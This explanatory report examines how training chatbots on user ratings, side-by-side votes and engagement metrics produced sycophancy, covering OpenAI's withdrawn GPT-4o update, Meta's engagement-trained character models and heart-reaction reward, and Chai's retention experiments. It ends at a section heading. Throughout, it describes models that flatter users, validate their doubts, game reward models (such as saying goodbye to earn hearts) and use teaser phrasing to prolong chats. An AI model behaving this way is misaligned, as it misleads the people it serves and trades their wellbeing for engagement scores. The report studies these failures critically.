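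Correcting sycophancy too strongly also causes problems, because a user who objects may have noticed a real mistake. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that suppressing a user's influence on the answer can make a model less reliable if it also stops the model from responding to good evidence.

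## What happened when OpenAI trained ChatGPT on user feedback?

In April 2025 OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward used to train ChatGPT. It finished releasing the new model on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later because the chatbot had become far too eager to please. Controlled experiments on this kind of training mostly used small models and simulated or paid raters. ChatGPT, by contrast, had 500 million weekly users, and OpenAI later explained in some detail what it had done. But the company had changed several things at once, so we can learn more about how a flattering model passes a company's tests than about which change made it flatter users.

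### The update and the rollback

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model since May 2024. To update such a model, OpenAI tests many small training changes separately, combines them into one model and evaluates the result before release. The April update included changes to how the model learned from feedback, how it used memory of earlier conversations and how recent its data was.

One of OpenAI's April changes was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It did not explain what the primary signal rewards or how much weight each component had.

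OpenAI's fixed tests of the model's abilities and behaviour gave generally good results, and users in the A/B test liked the new version. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each model, which it calls a vibe check. Some of them said that this model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. No test in the release process tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, so they were unlikely to detect a chatbot that was bad for well-meaning ones.

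OpenAI released the update because its numbers were good, despite a few people's unease. The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, which eased much of the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI said the withdrawn model had not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

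In its first statement after the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but it did not define the term. The definition matters because asking users a month later whether the advice was good would favour different models from checking whether they renewed their subscriptions.

In its fuller account of 2 May, OpenAI also promised to change how it releases models. Problems with a model's personality or honesty would be grounds for stopping a release, even if the A/B tests looked good. OpenAI would test for sycophancy before release, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

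### Version HH

OpenAI's staff called the April update HH, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers built many candidate versions and A/B tested the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. HH stood out, and four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

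The objection came from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which found that HH tried too hard to prolong conversations and praised users too much. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI says sycophancy never came up explicitly in its hands-on testing. Both accounts may be accurate if the discussion stayed out of the formal test results. But if a whole team had named the problem, OpenAI had the information it needed and gave it too little weight, rather than lacking a measurement.

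If the employees are right, OpenAI used user preference both to train HH, partly on thumbs ratings, and to compare it with other candidates, based on which one users liked and returned to. The Times reports that daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure by that April. It doesn't report how much better HH did on those rates, or how much they counted in the final decision.

Vocal users complained about absurd flattery as soon as they had the new version. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. These complaints don't necessarily contradict the A/B test, because A/B tests mostly measure averages. If one user in a thousand had objected loudly, that would have been 500,000 people, easily enough for an uproar, and the average rating could still have been excellent. Flattery is also easier to recognise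 across many answers than in one, and a compliment that may be pleasant on its own loses its value once you see everyone else getting the same one.

### Training on side-by-side choices

OpenAI had been training GPT-4o on user preferences well before it added the thumbs reward. In December 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and that OpenAI trained the model on their choices (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*). OpenAI called this "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. The article draws heavily on unnamed people who worked on the model.

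OpenAI used similar comparisons to calculate an internal win rate, much like Arena's. Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on user signals showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning. But when OpenAI entered one on Arena anonymously, it did far better than the company had expected, and GPT-4o went to the top of the leaderboard with record scores. Schechner and colleagues also report that the approach brought in many more daily users, an increase that one person who worked on the model called a "'wow' bump" rather than just a statistically significant one.

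If these sources are right, a model's votes rose a great deal while its measured ability hardly changed. The votes may still reflect real improvements that tests of science and reasoning miss, such as in drafting an email or explaining a recipe. It is also hard to tell how much preference training contributed to the rise in daily users, because GPT-4o could work with sound and images as well as text.

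Some employees warned that relying too much on user signals could make the model unsafe. One person described the process as training a model to have the same preferences as users, then letting the algorithm "max out the score", which roughly describes overoptimisation.

The rollback did not remove the sycophancy. OpenAI restored a version from late March, which its staff called GG, and described it as more balanced. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these included GG. They report that OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

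### Which change was responsible?

OpenAI named several changes in the April update, and it had different evidence about each.

| Change | How it could increase flattery | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs ratings as a reward | Users may reward answers that agree with them | Feedback can favour agreeable answers, which probably amplified the shift |
| Less influence for the primary reward | A restraint on flattery becomes weaker | OpenAI believes that the changes together had this effect |
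| Memory | The model can fit its answers to what it has stored about the user | Memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases, but there is no evidence that it does so broadly |
| Fresher data | OpenAI suggested no mechanism | It may have contributed in combination with the rest |

OpenAI called this an early assessment. The Times reports more firmly that teams examined what went into HH and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This agrees with the experiments in which preference training increased agreement. But GG was already sycophantic before HH added the thumbs reward, so that reward cannot explain all of GPT-4o's flattery. The older training on side-by-side choices is an obvious possible cause of the rest, although neither newspaper establishes this.

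OpenAI had tested each change individually before combining them, and each had looked beneficial. These tests gave little protection because small effects can compound. Suppose a model flatters in 2% of its answers, and each of three changes has the same effect as 0.1 points of extra reward for flattery. With β = 0.1, as in the earlier example, each change multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by about 2.7. One change raises the share of flattering answers to 5%, which testers could easily overlook. All three together multiply the odds by 20 and raise the share to 29%.

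OpenAI could separate the causes by retraining the model several times, leaving out a different change each time, and giving every version the same sycophancy test. It reported no such experiment in either of its two accounts. The rollback can't separate the causes because it removed all the changes at once. Given what OpenAI's teams reportedly found, the thumbs reward is still the most likely main cause of the sudden jump in April, but nobody outside the company can say how much of the jump it caused.

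### Time spent and return visits

OpenAI denies that it tries to hold people's attention. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it said it cared less about "time spent or clicks" than about whether people left having done what they came to do, and that less time in the product often means it worked. OpenAI does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it believes this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. On 4 August, the day it published the statement, it also began suggesting breaks during long sessions.

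There are good reasons for this position. A chatbot that settles a tax question in two minutes has done better than one that takes twenty, but a company that maximised time spent would prefer the slower one. If a user returns the following week with another tax question, that is a decent sign that the first answer worked, and arguably a better one than a thumbs-up, which the user may have pressed before submitting the form.

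HH reportedly did well on return visits too, yet OpenAI withdrew it within days and described its answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous". A higher return rate in an A/B test therefore doesn't establish that a model is more useful. OpenAI could reply that such tests are too short and that people would have tired of the flattery after a few months. That may well be true, but then only return rates over a much longer period would support the company's claim.

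A company can keep a promise about time spent while pushing hard for return visits, because someone can visit every day and stay for only two minutes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI set roughly this kind of target in October 2025, when Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

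Daily active users can increase because new people sign up or existing users visit more often, and a faster or more reliable chatbot could lead to both. The target still gave OpenAI's product teams a reason to favour whichever model brought people back. Neither newspaper reports that OpenAI used return visits directly as a training reward, which would have been a much bigger step.

### The code red memo

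Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's models on Arena in November 2025. In early December, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to focus on ChatGPT and suspend side projects such as the video generator Sora for eight weeks. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI also delayed its advertising work. According to the Journal, the memo's top priority was improving OpenAI's models through "better use of user signals", and Altman gave the example that "we should be at the top of things like LM arena".

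Altman's example is strong evidence that OpenAI treated its Arena rank as a goal, because he was the chief executive writing to staff and he linked the rank directly to the use of user signals. His wording leaves it unclear whether he wanted the rank for its own sake or as a sign that the models were improving in general.

Altman's phrase "better use" is also ambiguous. The Journal took it to mean relying more on one-click feedback. Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, went further, writing that OpenAI was doubling down on such feedback even if that made its models more sycophantic. Altman's quoted words don't go that far, since "better use" could equally mean filtering out votes for flattering answers. The Journal reports that Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of the approach. A spokeswoman said that OpenAI balanced user feedback with expert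 review and safety systems so that ChatGPT could be warmer without becoming overly agreeable.

Arena can't show whether such filtering has worked, because its voters may enjoy the flattery too. OpenAI would need a separate sycophancy test and the willingness to accept a lower Arena rank when the two conflicted.

### The protests over GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it called "less effusively agreeable". In the system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, OpenAI listed less sycophancy among the model's main advances. Many users disliked GPT-5 and found it cold. OpenAI gave in within 24 hours and restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. One user told Altman that the upgrade had "killed off someone I have grown to appreciate as a friend and companion".

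OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, partly because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so 0.1% could still be several hundred thousand people. If the percentage refers to all users, it also understates GPT-4o's appeal, because most of them had no paid subscription and couldn't choose it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some of those who could choose it were attached enough to build their own substitutes.

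These protests count against the idea that people like an agreeable chatbot only in the moment. The protesters had used GPT-4o for months and still wanted it back, and one told Altman to take their strong bonds with it "as a measure of success". But they were the people most attached to the model, so their views don't represent those of users who had quietly grown tired of it or had come to harm.

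They may also have missed GPT-4o's warmth more than its agreement. A chatbot can be warm while telling someone they are wrong. OpenAI said that feedback from GPT-4o's admirers had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust warmth and enthusiasm. These settings let people have a friendlier chatbot without imposing it on everyone, but users can still choose a tone that is bad for them.

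### Teasers and flattery in 2026

The next complaint was about how answers ended. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March 2026 as an improvement in tone and conversational flow, and its *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) attributes the changes directly to user feedback. About two weeks later, the company updated the model to reduce what it called "teaser-style phrasing", lines such as "You'll never believe…" that hint at something interesting but withhold it until the user asks. TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says* (2026) describes a similar effort in GPT-5.4.

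TechRadar's writer considered the phrasing clickbait, designed to keep people in the conversation. It could plausibly have that effect, but the claim about design is a guess, because OpenAI's release note doesn't explain where the habit came from. It could have come from training that rewarded another message from the user, or from training on answers that end with a sincere offer of further help, if the model learned to exaggerate the offer. A year earlier, Model Behavior had similarly found the HH version too eager to keep the conversation going. In both cases OpenAI removed the behaviour after users complained, so a habit that kept people talking without annoying them might have lasted longer.

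OpenAI has kept making corrections of this kind. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the company's announcements, includes a May update to GPT-5.5 Instant that reduced overly long and bullet-heavy answers. Arena's voters have tended to reward length, so this change went against what wins votes. On 29 October, OpenAI updated GPT-6 to "reduce overly flattering language", a year and a half after it withdrew HH for the same fault.

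Outsiders can't easily tell how sycophantic ChatGPT now is. In September 2026, TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reported that some users thought it was as bad as ever, while the reporter's own five tests suggested otherwise. Five tests are very few, and the users who complain are not a random sample.

System cards offer more systematic evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the system card for two October models, describes tests of mental-health conversations, with simulated users who try to provoke bad answers, and tests of whether the models deceive people. These tests are relevant to some of the most serious situations in which a chatbot might tell people what they want to hear, but a model could do well on them and still praise business plans regardless of merit.

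### Advertising as an incentive

ChatGPT carried no ads until February 2026, so advertising can't have been the direct motive for training HH on what users liked. Subscriptions and growth already gave OpenAI reasons to please its users. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) cites the Wall Street Journal's finding that ChatGPT missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and had trouble keeping subscribers.

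Ads could change which user behaviour earns OpenAI money. A subscriber on a fixed monthly fee brings in the same amount however much they use ChatGPT, and each extra message adds to OpenAI's computing costs. With ads, each extra message is also another chance to show one. According to OpenAI's help pages, advertisers can pay by the view or by the click. Paying by the view rewards a higher volume of messages, while paying by the click can make a short question about something the user might buy, such as running shoes, worth more than an hour of small talk. When the test began, OpenAI let free users turn ads off in exchange for fewer daily messages, so it evidently expects ads to cover at least part of the cost of those messages.

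In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI made several promises meant to limit this incentive. Ads would not influence answers, and the company would not sell conversations to advertisers. It also repeated that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. The advertising test excluded users under 18 and kept ads away from sensitive subjects, including mental health and politics. A long conversation about someone's despair should therefore earn no advertising revenue directly, though it might build a habit that brings the person back for conversations that can carry ads.

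An opinion column carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026) called the promise about time spent the hardest to keep. Outsiders also can't easily check it, because they can't see which metrics OpenAI uses to train its models or to choose between them. Even if OpenAI keeps the promise, it could still optimise for daily visits or the number of messages, either of which would create more room for ads.

OpenAI's advertising revenue is still modest for a company of its size. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put it at an annualised $1 billion at the end of August, when ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users. That is less than a dollar per user per year. ChatGPT Go, the cheapest subscription, costs $8 a month in the United States, so about 10.4 million Go subscribers would bring in as much. If a model annoyed people into cancelling, OpenAI could easily lose more in subscriptions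 than it gained from extra ads.

The balance may shift, because OpenAI's advertising business is growing quickly. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* put the number of advertisers at 20,000 in late August. By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

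The October update to GPT-6 reduced flattery for Free and Go users and for people who hadn't signed in, but left the main GPT-6 model on the more expensive Plus and Pro plans unchanged. The Free and Go versions carry the ads, so if advertising were already making ChatGPT more flattering, the effect should be strongest there. The update is only weak evidence that advertising has had no effect, because OpenAI may have been fixing a fault that was worse in the cheaper versions.

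## What happens when a chatbot is trained to raise engagement?

OpenAI says that it doesn't try to keep people in ChatGPT for longer. Meta has been more open about wanting engagement from the AI characters that users create and talk to for entertainment or company on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Few companies have published anything comparable to *CharacterFlywheel*, a paper that Meta engineers published in March 2026. It says that engagement is the goal, defines engagement with formulas and gives results for 15 versions of the model behind the characters.

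### One training cycle

Engagement is hard to train on directly because reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer, and engagement is a measure of how thousands of people behave over a week. Meta's engineers therefore trained reward models to estimate how engaging an answer was, trained the chatbot to get higher rewards, and then ran an A/B test to see whether people used it more. They developed seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and then released a new one roughly every month until March 2025.

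Each cycle began with conversations from the version in use. Filters removed private and unsafe material, and software discarded near-duplicates and balanced the rest. At least 10% of the samples had to come from the start of a conversation, because first impressions matter. No single character could supply more than 3% of the samples.

Trained annotators then read the character's description and the conversation so far, and chose the more engaging of two replies. In some sessions they chatted with the character themselves and judged each pair of replies as it arrived. They also marked needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrote poor replies. Meta dropped pairs that differed too much in length or number of emoji, so that the reward model would not learn to favour those features.

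Meta trained two preference models on these choices. One scored each answer separately, and those scores guided the reinforcement learning. The other compared two answers and picked the better one, and engineers used it as a second check when they evaluated a new version. Smaller models predicted whether real users would write again within ten minutes, press thumbs up or down, send a heart or leave written feedback.

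The engineers then fine-tuned the model. For each prompt from real users, one of several models wrote a batch of answers, and the answer with the highest reward became a training example if its reward passed a set threshold. The engineers mixed in ordinary training data from Llama 3.1, the Meta model they had started from, to preserve its general abilities. They then used a short round of direct preference optimisation to fix urgent problems with safety and style, followed by reinforcement learning to raise the model's preference scores.

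This last step improved one reply at a time and treated the earlier conversation as fixed, so it couldn't reward a reply for bringing someone back days later. Return visits influenced the model mainly through the A/B test, in which, for seven days, about 10% of users got the new version and another 10% kept the old one.

Meta had to repeat the cycle often because its data went out of date quickly. In one A/B test, a model trained on prompts from conversations with the latest version had 10.6% more engagement depth than one trained on prompts from earlier versions. The reward models also went out of date. On new comparisons from live chats, they matched the annotators' choices only 50% to 55% of the time, little better than chance. Training them on the new comparisons raised this to between 63% and 67%.

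Annotators also disagree about what is engaging, so the reward that guides the process is only a rough estimate. On pairs where three annotators all agreed, training raised a reward model's accuracy from 67% to 71%. Measured against the vote of one randomly chosen annotator, accuracy rose only from 59% to 60%.

### Breadth and depth

Meta measured engagement in two ways. Breadth is the average share of days on which people used the characters:

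breadth = average over all users in the test of (days active / days in the test).

Depth is the amount of use among people who used them at all:

depth = total engagement / number of users with any engagement.

The paper's appendix suggests that "engagement" here means messages sent. For both measures, the lift is the percentage change from the old model to the new one:

lift = 100 × (value with the new model / value with the old model − 1).

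Suppose the test includes 100 people. Twenty regulars chat on five days of the week and send 100 messages each, 40 casual users chat on one day and send five messages each, and the other 40 never open a chat. Breadth, the share of people who chat on an average day, is 20%. Depth, the average number of messages sent that week by each person who chats, is about 37. If a new model drives away half of the casual users, depth rises by 43% although nobody sends more messages, because regulars make up a larger share of the remaining users. Breadth falls by 14%, to about 17%. A rise in both measures is therefore much better evidence of increased use than a rise in depth alone.

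### What the public versions gained

The table shows each public version's lift over its predecessor. The win rate is how often the reward model rated the new version's answers better than the old version's. Meta calculated it separately for prompts from the public and prompts from its own testers and contractors.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
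|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Meta counts seven of the eight versions as having raised engagement. That is slightly generous, since version 8 lost a little breadth and only versions 10, 11, 13 and 14 raised both breadth and depth by more than chance would explain. But the largest gains are well beyond chance. If every change had lasted and compounded, the eight versions together would have raised depth by about 74% and breadth by about 21%.

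We can't tell whether the gains lasted, because a seven-day test may capture people's curiosity about a new style they later tire of. Total engagement grew over the period, but the engineers don't attribute all of that growth to the model.

Some of the gains also had little to do with conversation. Version 9, which introduced pictures on request, had a 1.7% lift in breadth. Version 10 could send pictures without being asked, which Meta considers the main reason for its 2.1% lift.

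The model also got better at staying in character. An AI judge rated 26.6% of version 2's answers as breaking the character's instructions, compared with 5.8% of version 8's. On a broader set of conversations, the rate fell less, from about 27% to 16%. Meta had annotators provoke characters into breaking their instructions and then rewrite the answers that broke them, so the improvement came at least partly from this separate work. The results show that a company can improve engagement and obedience together, but not that training for engagement makes a model more obedient.

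General ability fell at first. Version 7 scored 50.5% on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, while the Llama model it was built on scored 68.0%. Later versions recovered part of the loss, and version 14 scored 58.7%. Programming ability, however, continued to decline. On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, Llama scored 86.0%, version 7 scored 66.6% and version 14 scored 55.8%. Few people ask character chatbots to write Python, so the A/B tests gave Meta little reason to care about this decline.

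### What went wrong with version 12

The reward model scored version 12's answers higher than its predecessor's on 70.7% of prompts from the public, the highest rate of any version. But engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth did not change. On internal prompts, version 12's answers scored higher only 43.7% of the time.

The engineers attribute this to overoptimisation. Reinforcement learning had pushed the chatbot towards answers unlike those the annotators had compared, and the reward model's scores were unreliable there. The second preference model's results showed little sign of the problem, giving the chatbot a win rate of 66.8% on public prompts. That model was trained on the same annotators' choices, so it probably shared many of the reward model's errors.

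The loss of depth barely exceeded its 2.7-point margin of error, so version 12 may have been no worse than version 11. It was still a failure, because a record reward-model score produced no gain.

Meta responded with a rule that win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%. According to the paper, later versions kept to it, but version 14 had a win rate of 68.1% on public prompts and the largest gain in breadth of any version. Version 11 had also exceeded 65% and done very well. The gap between win rates on public and internal prompts might be a better warning sign, since it was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version. But one failure is too little evidence to choose a threshold for either measure.

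The engineers also blamed version 12's heavy use of emoji, which they reduced in later versions. Their figures only weakly support this explanation. Emoji appeared in 16.7% of version 12's answers, compared with 15.9% for version 11 and 27.8% for version 1. These figures come from internal prompts and show how many answers contained emoji, not how many emoji each answer contained, so the public may have seen a sharper increase.

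In a separate experiment, Meta removed every emoji from the text before the reward model scored it, so including one could not raise an answer's score. The average number of emoji per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning.

The engineers attribute the rise in emoji to the conversations used as training prompts. A language model tends to continue in the style of the text before it, so if the character's earlier messages contain emoji, its next message probably will too. This explains why emoji appear, but not fully why they became more common during training, since the prompts contained them from the start. The reward model may have scored cheerful wording higher. The chatbot tends to use cheerful wording and emoji together, so training it to be more cheerful could have increased both, even though the reward model received only the words.

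Training on the same conversations without the emoji in the earlier messages would help separate these explanations. Meta now cleans its training prompts in a similar way. Cleaning both prompts and fine-tuning examples reduced overused phrases such as "OMG" and "mind blown" by 60% in public chats, which supports the engineers' view that a model picks up habits from the conversation history.

### Why Meta kept thumbs out of reinforcement learning

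In a small study, Meta found that its predictors of real users' behaviour, namely whether they would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation, mostly agreed with the preference model based on annotators' opinions about which versions were better. It still decided not to use these predictors as rewards in reinforcement learning.

Thumbs-up data is biased because people skip the button after clarifying questions and press it while saying goodbye. A model trained to predict thumbs-ups therefore learns to favour long answers and flattery.

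The other reasons concern the conversation around the answer. The balance of positive and negative reactions differed greatly between, for example, romantic role-play and requests for pictures, so a predictor can be quite accurate just by recognising the type of conversation, without judging the answer. The predictors also relied too much on the user's mood in earlier messages. A user who has been enjoying the conversation will probably like the next reply too, even if it is mediocre.

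These flaws matter less when a company only wants to forecast how many thumbs-up ratings a model will get. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot can exploit them thousands of times, for instance by ending every reply with a warm farewell.

Meta still used the predictors as extra scores when it ranked candidate answers for fine-tuning. This gives the chatbot less opportunity to exploit their errors, because the predictors only help choose among answers that a model has already written. But the chatbot learned from examples that Meta had selected partly because the user was likely to write back.

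### Training on hearts

Another team at Meta did use a user signal as a direct reward. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's general assistant to earn "Love" reactions, which are hearts that users can attach to a message. They trained a reward model on a million conversations to predict these reactions. They then trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in how much weight this reward had alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

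| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, at about one per thousand messages, so the 28% increase amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million messages. The same training lowered the model's helpfulness score by 16%. It also lowered the model's score from the safety reward model, partly because people seldom send a heart to a chatbot that has refused a request.

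The model's tone became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The model also began to end conversations. Messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as others to receive a heart, because people often close a chat with a heart. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. When a user typed gibberish, the version that gave hearts more weight sometimes repeatedly wished them a fantastic day and said goodbye.

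Han and colleagues had chosen hearts partly because they correlated with user retention. People who gave hearts to a larger share of the answers on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. A share ten percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. But ten points is a very large difference when users give a heart only once in a thousand messages. Even if hearts caused people to stay, 280 more hearts per million messages would raise the odds by only about 0.02%.

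Before training, the heart predictor's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the number of hearts in A/B tests across ten earlier models. None of those models had been trained directly on hearts, so none had learned to get them by saying goodbye. The predictor was good at comparing ordinary models, and it correctly forecast that hearts would go up, but the assumption that more hearts meant a better assistant did not hold.

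### What Meta did not measure

*CharacterFlywheel* lists wellbeing among the purposes of Meta's characters but reports no measure of it. The engineers tracked emoji, lists, preachiness, needless refusals and the share of cheerful answers. They didn't ask users whether they felt better or lonelier after a month, slept less, or wished they had spent the time differently. The paper describes filters and reviews for safety, but its table of results has no row for unsafe answers.

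Averages also don't show who accounts for the extra use. In the earlier example, depth would rise by 19% if each of the 20 regulars sent 21 more messages a week and everyone else carried on as before. The same rise could come from small increases among all 60 active users. The first case would be more worrying, because the people who already chat most would be chatting even more, but Meta's formula gives the same result for both.

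The engineers should have reported separate figures for romantic conversations. They label chats by purpose, and romance is one of the labels. They noticed that choosing the prompts with the lowest reward scores for training would have over-represented role-play and romance fourfold, so they changed the selection method. They could have reported how much of the gain in depth came from such chats and from their heaviest users, but they didn't.

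### Chai and the difference between long chats and return visits

Chai, an app for talking to AI characters, ran similar experiments years earlier with much weaker models. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) selected the best of four drafts of each reply (best-of-N selection) without changing the chatbot itself.

The researchers built reward models for three targets: whether the user would keep writing, whether the user would accept the reply instead of requesting a new one, and whether both would happen. New users then spent 30 days with one of these systems or with the ordinary chatbot. The table shows how the results for each system differed from those for the ordinary chatbot.

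| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The system that lengthened conversations the most had the smallest gain in retention. Training a chatbot to avoid replies that users reject barely lengthened conversations but kept twice as many additional users as that system did. A likely reason is that a request for a new reply is a clear complaint, while another message can come from a happy user or a frustrated one.

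Star ratings helped less. Selecting for the top rating of four stars lengthened conversations by 1.2%, which is within the margin of error, while selecting for at least three stars lengthened them by 9.8%. About 84% of ratings were already four stars, so the rare low ratings provided most of the information. Adding one second of delay shortened conversations by 3%.

A company ran these experiments on its own app, and the figures are relative, so a 30% gain could mean that 13 users in 100 stayed instead of 10. The chatbot was also tiny by today's standards. Rejecting its worst replies may have prevented a lot of nonsense, which would help a modern model less.

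However, the conflict between long chats and return visits has appeared elsewhere. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) analysed data from Zo, a discontinued Microsoft chatbot, and found that people with very long sessions tended to have fewer of them, while the most frequent visitors had shorter ones. This is only a correlation, and some people may have satisfied their curiosity in one long session.

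Meta's depth measure can't distinguish the two patterns, because it counts a week's messages however they are spread across sessions. The breadth measure partly makes up for this by counting active days. But neither measure would show that a model that did well for a week had fewer users left after a month.

Chai has continued to pursue retention. Its undated news page, *AI Post Training*, announces a tenfold increase in computing power for reinforcement learning, this time on a version of DeepSeek V4. The page also lists a talk by a Chai researcher about optimising for user retention, but it doesn't specify the reward used in the training.

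MLST's *Blurring Reality*, a podcast episode that Chai sponsored in 2025, discusses what happens when a chatbot trained for engagement starts to end every message with a question. People feel obliged to answer questions, so the habit keeps a conversation going even when the user has little left to say. Meta's assistant, which was trained on heart reactions from users, learned to ask fewer questions instead. Each model learned whatever most reliably produced the user behaviour it was rewarded for.

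### What other companies have disclosed

Elon Musk's xAI has reportedly measured engagement by how long people talk to its chatbot, Grok. Musk promoted this measure, called "user active seconds", according to *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* (Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, Washington Post, 2026). The claim comes from two unnamed people, and neither Musk nor xAI responded to the newspaper's detailed request for comment.

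The evidence about Grok's companion characters is firmer, because the reporters obtained the characters' instructions from the website's source code and verified them. One instruction was for Ani, an anime-style character, to be extremely jealous and to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION". Another was for a companion to bring up a fun question or a random story if the conversation stalled.

These system prompts show what xAI wanted the characters to do, but not that it trained Grok to do it, because a company can get clingy behaviour from a model by prompting alone. Siddiqui and colleagues also report that xAI staff trained Grok on sexually explicit conversations, but they don't report that active seconds were ever used as a reward.

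Character.AI, one of the largest companion apps, has mostly disclosed engineering details. AI Engineer's *Conversational AI and interactive entertainment* describes Character.AI's Kaiju models as designed for engaging conversation and efficient serving. A summary by Blockchain News mentions "reinforcement learning based on user feedback", but as part of the models' safety training. Neither explains which feedback Character.AI used or what behaviour it rewarded.

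This secrecy is common. Lambert writes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that training a model's personality is essential work at leading laboratories, but that academic research has barely covered it.

*Building and Aligning a Dialogue LLM with User Data and RL*, an undated post by engineers who don't name their employer, goes further than Meta's paper. It describes reward models that predict whether a user will return the next day or the next week. The engineers also suggest combining several rewards in whatever proportions best raise seven-day retention. They call retention-based rewards "still experimental" and report no finished A/B tests of them.

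The same post treats the high accuracy of these retention predictors as a possible warning sign, with good reason. Someone who has chatted every night for a month will probably come back tomorrow whatever the chatbot writes tonight. A predictor can be very accurate by recognising habitual users, yet give almost the same score to a good reply and a bad one. Han and colleagues also warn that retention is much harder to model than hearts, because it is so distant from any single answer. For now, this difficulty may limit training on return visits more than any company's policy does. But a company can still run an A/B test and release whichever version brings more people back.

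## Is what people prefer, or return to, good for them?

Usage figures can't show whether people return to a chatbot because it helps them or return out of habit and later regret it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that a company can confuse the two even if it only wants its users to be happy. They compare the company to a party host whose guest has absent-mindedly eaten a whole bowl of crisps. The host may take the empty bowl as a request for more, while the guest hopes somebody will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

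### How more use can mean less value

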